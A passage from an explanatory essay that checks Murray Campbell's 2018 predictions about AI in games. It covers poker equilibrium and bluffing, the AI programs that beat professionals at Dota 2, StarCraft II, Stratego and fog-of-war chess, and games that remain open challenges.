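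That score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so some of the perfect score depended on people tailoring the test conditions to the model. That is still much less tailoring than training a new network for every game. AlphaZero could not have come close to even the lower score, because it needed the rules and millions of practice games before it could play well.

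NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* is more skeptical, arguing that AI remains limited outside well-structured areas like programming. It compares programming to a game with clear rules and immediate feedback, and attributes AI's success there to extensive training on that particular game. The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken this argument for small unfamiliar games, but they don't settle it for longer and less tidy ones.

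Whether Campbell's prediction was right depends on what he meant by machine reasoning. He was right that broader AI would need reasoning, since today's models reason through problems in steps and this has been important to their progress. But they acquire this ability largely through machine learning, including reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. On a plain reading, this counts against his prediction, because he listed machine reasoning among the "other types of AI" that would have to be added to machine learning.

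Campbell would have a better case if he pointed to the tools that models use. Many models can run ordinary computer programs, and some use proof checkers, which verify each step of a mathematical argument by fixed rules. Pairing a model with such tools is the kind of combination he recommended, much as AlphaZero combined a learned network with a human-designed tree search. The tools make AI systems more capable and reliable, but most of the systems' breadth comes from the learned model.

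## Which games did Campbell say would be harder, and what happened to them?

In *Science*, Campbell wrote that AI's next challenges should come from "a new generation of games." ETCentric's *DeepMind's AlphaZero Defeats Leading Chess Game Engine* (2018) quoted this sentence while summarizing an article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. According to that summary, he was referring to games of imperfect information, such as poker, StarCraft II, Dota and Minecraft. He told Spectrum that the multiplayer games would be a "good interim step" toward games that involve language, which "open up still greater realms of complexity."

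By 2017, DeepStack and Libratus had already beaten professionals at one kind of poker, two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. DeepStack came mainly from the University of Alberta and Libratus from Carnegie Mellon, the two universities where Campbell had studied. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus outplayed champions with aggressive "overbets," bets larger than the pot, which were not part of top-level play at the time. Neither program could simply have used AlphaZero's search method, because it doesn't work when players have information their opponents can't see.

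### Why AlphaZero's search doesn't work for poker

A game with a single bet illustrates the problem. The pot holds 1 chip. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to get a winning or a losing hand, and only she knows which she has. She can bet 1 chip or check. If she checks, the players show their hands and the stronger hand wins the pot. If she bets, her opponent can fold and give her the pot, or call by putting in 1 chip.

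She should always bet her winning hands, since this earns at least as much as checking. The difficult part is how often to bluff. Let b be the share of her losing hands that she bets. Then b / (1 + b) of all her bets are bluffs. If the opponent calls, he gains 2 chips against a bluff (the pot and her bet) and loses 1 against a winning hand, so on average he gains

2 · b / (1 + b) − 1 / (1 + b) = (2b − 1) / (1 + b)

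Folding gains him nothing. He should always fold when b is below one half and always call when it is above. At exactly one half, the choice makes no difference.

| Bettor's losing hands | Opponent's best reply | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | Always fold | 0.50 |
| Bluffs with half | Calling and folding are equally good | 0.75 |
| Always bluffs | Always call | 0.50 |

The opponent's best strategy is to call half the time. If he does, a bluff wins 1 chip as often as it loses 1, so it is worth 0 on average, the same as checking a losing hand. The two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only his own strategy.

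AlphaZero's search estimates the expected result of each position and favors moves that lead to the best results. Here, bluffing and checking would tie, and she couldn't tell from the tie that she should bluff exactly half the time. If she always makes the same choice, she ends up in the first or last row of the table, and an observant opponent takes a third of her winnings. The value of a bluff can't be determined from her current position alone, because it depends on how often the opponent calls, which in turn depends on how she plays all the other hands she might have held.

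Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, made the same argument with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, every choice has an average score of zero, so looking one move ahead can't recover the percentages.

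### How poker programs got around the problem

Brown and colleagues solved it by changing what counts as a position. Suppose two players each get one hidden card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. Now suppose only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee chooses an action at random using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone can then calculate how likely each player is to hold each card.

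The two games are strategically identical, but the second has no private information. Its positions consist of the public events so far plus 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. These positions do have definite values, so a program can learn those values through self-play. The program, ReBeL, used search both in training and in play, as AlphaZero does, and beat a top professional at two-player hold'em. In a game with no hidden information, its method becomes similar to AlphaZero's.

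DeepStack had also used probabilities of this kind, but its developers trained its value network on randomly generated situations. Brown and colleagues compared this to learning Go by placing stones at random. Most of the generated poker situations would never come up in real play, so DeepStack's developers had to add handcrafted features and expert knowledge of poker.

Pluribus, which beat elite professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019, computed several complete strategies before play, without search. During a hand, it looked a limited number of moves ahead and let every player choose among those strategies at the end of each line. AlphaZero would have used a single fixed value there. Pluribus therefore favored a bluff only if it worked against opponents who could adjust. The mathematical guarantees for equilibrium play cover two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss,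 but they don't extend to six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

### Were Dota 2 and StarCraft II two to three years away?

Campbell told IEEE Spectrum that these games were slightly harder than Go. "I think both games are within two to three years of solution," he said, as quoted in The Irish Times' *DeepMind’s AlphaZero teaches itself to beat humans at chess, Go and Shogi*. The later end of that range was about December 2021. He can't have meant "solution" in the technical sense of a solved game.

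In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's main building, and each player controls one character, or hero. In StarCraft II, players usually compete one against one, gathering resources and building armies. Both games hide much of the map and have enormous state spaces (all the situations that can arise) and action sets (all the moves available in a given situation). The table compares them with board games. Its figures come from OpenAI and DeepMind and depend partly on how each company divided up the controls.

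| | Actions available at one time | Decisions in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 35 | About 80 |
| Go | About 250 | About 150 |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 20,000 |
| StarCraft II | About 10^26 | Up to tens of thousands |

In February 2018, Quanta Magazine (2018) described competing with top humans at StarCraft II as beyond the reach of AI. AI had made more progress at Dota 2. Campbell said a group had already beaten the best players at a restricted version, which was an overstatement if he meant the five-player game. OpenAI reported in August 2018 that its program, OpenAI Five, had beaten a team of players in the 99.95th percentile, four of whom had played professionally. Later that month it lost two games to stronger professionals, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). Campbell may have meant one-against-one Dota, where an earlier OpenAI program had beaten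 professionals in 2017.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the program's ten months of training. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions. A win or loss after 20,000 decisions is a very sparse signal, so the team also rewarded intermediate achievements such as collecting resources. The program's network chose each action directly, without lookahead search.

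OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the match rules excluded items that let one player control several units. There are 19,448 ways to choose ten heroes from 17, compared with about 90 trillion from 117. OpenAI also scripted some decisions, including the order in which heroes bought items.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in games that people abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all.

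Progress came even faster in StarCraft II. On December 19, 2018, 12 days after Campbell's article appeared, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest professionals, 5–0. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), published in January 2019, also reported a 5–0 win over Dario "TLO" Wünsch. But these games used only one map and one of the game's three races, which wasn't the race TLO specialized in. AlphaStar also saw all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. It averaged fewer actions per minute than either professional, but its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than theirs. MaNa beat a version that used a camera and had trained for only seven days.

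By October 2019, AlphaStar could play all three races through a camera view. DeepMind capped it at 22 actions every five seconds, and a professional player approved the conditions. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019) reported that the program ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official game server.

Instead of relying on self-play from scratch, DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games, which was enough to beat 84% of active players, and kept steering it toward human strategies afterward. According to DeepMind, there was almost no chance of finding winning strategies among so many actions without this help. Ordinary self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving, much as a program might switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepMind therefore trained a "league" that included programs trained only to expose the main program's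 weaknesses.

If "solution" meant beating professionals, Campbell was too cautious. So was Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, who told Scientific American that he hadn't expected such strong play so soon, "maybe not for another couple of years."

If it meant beating the best players under the full rules, neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar has met that standard in published results. AlphaStar came closer because it played the full game. But its October evaluation was a server ranking, not a match against the world's best players, who could still be stronger than a system ranked above 99.8% of active players. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. OpenAI Five did beat the best team, but in a version of the game with 100 heroes missing.

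The stricter reading fits Campbell's words better, because he put the solution two to three years away even though he thought the best players had already lost at a restricted version of Dota 2. By that standard, he was too optimistic about Dota 2 and nearly right about StarCraft II.

### Stratego and fog-of-war chess

When AlphaZero's paper came out, Julian Schrittwieser of DeepMind named Stratego as another game that could challenge such algorithms, as Dennin reported in *How DeepMind Developed an Eerily Self-Taught A.I. That Can Outsmart Humans*. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. A program therefore can't list a probability for every arrangement, as the poker programs did for every hand.

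DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego through self-play alone, without search. It reached an expert level, but the best humans were still better. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put DeepNash's computing cost in the millions of dollars. Their program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train and was the first to outplay the top humans. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

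Ataraxos learns from scratch by self-play, modified to address the problem in the poker example. A learner that responds too strongly to its latest results will bluff constantly, get called, stop bluffing, and then start bluffing again. Sokota and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that discourages extreme strategies. They used a strong penalty and large updates early in training, then reduced both together.

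They also restored search. A separate network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are likely to be. Ataraxos uses it to generate plausible arrangements, then plays out its candidate moves in each one to estimate their values. It shifts its move probabilities slightly toward the better moves, as in one more step of training, and chooses from the new probabilities. This keeps the mixture of moves that makes a player hard to read, whereas AlphaZero would play the move it had explored most.

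Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in an opponent that did not adapt to him, and he earned a bonus for each win or draw, so the result is more convincing than one from a short exhibition match. But researchers found KataGo's weakness by training a program specifically to beat it, and a 20-game match against one person is a much weaker test.

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) introduced Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked player by 16 games to four. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move, a typical speed for this version of chess. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 games against a wider range of players, and it ran on ordinary consumer hardware.

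Its search builds on Student of Games (2023), a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information. Like AlphaZero, Student of Games adds positions to its search gradually. It repeatedly calculates how much better each alternative would have done and shifts probability toward those that would have done better, rather than simply averaging the positions' values. In the one-bet poker game, this would raise the share of bluffs when the opponent folds too often and lower it when he calls too often. Over many rounds, the average share would settle at one half.

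Earlier methods also had to consider every position consistent with what both players know, including what each knows about the other's knowledge. There are at most about 1.6 million such positions in two-player hold'em, but there can be 10^18 in fog-of-war chess. Obscuro drops a position once it can infer that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this shortcut can discard relevant positions, but it worked well in practice.

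Obscuro took its neural network for evaluating positions from Stockfish 14 instead of learning to evaluate them by playing fog-of-war chess. That network scores positions as if both players could see the whole board. When Obscuro's designers replaced it with a crude formula that counted only material and visible squares, the program still scored 55% against the previous best program, compared with 85% for the full version. So the new search was an improvement by itself, but much of Obscuro's strength came from knowledge of ordinary chess.

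### Games that are still open

The most recent result is for Generals.io, a small real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. In June 2026, Straka, Lisý and Schmid presented a program for it in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. The program needed much less help than AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. They trained it for seven days on four graphics processors, using plain self-play and rewarding only wins and losses. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Generals.io has far fewer kinds of units and actions than StarCraft II, so it's unclear whether the same method would work there.

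Some older games also remain open challenges for AI. Kriegspiel, invented in 1899, is a version of chess in which players can't see the opponent's pieces and rely on an umpire's announcements. Zhang and Sandholm wrote that no program had achieved strong performance at it. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, two players cooperate against a third without seeing each other's hands. Ataraxos's designers built a version for dou dizhu that beat the best existing programs, but didn't test it against top human players.

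Minecraft is an odd entry on the list because it has no opponent and no single way to win. Campbell placed language games beyond all of these. The closest test so far is Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played it well but fell well short of beating the best players, ranking in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game in an online league.
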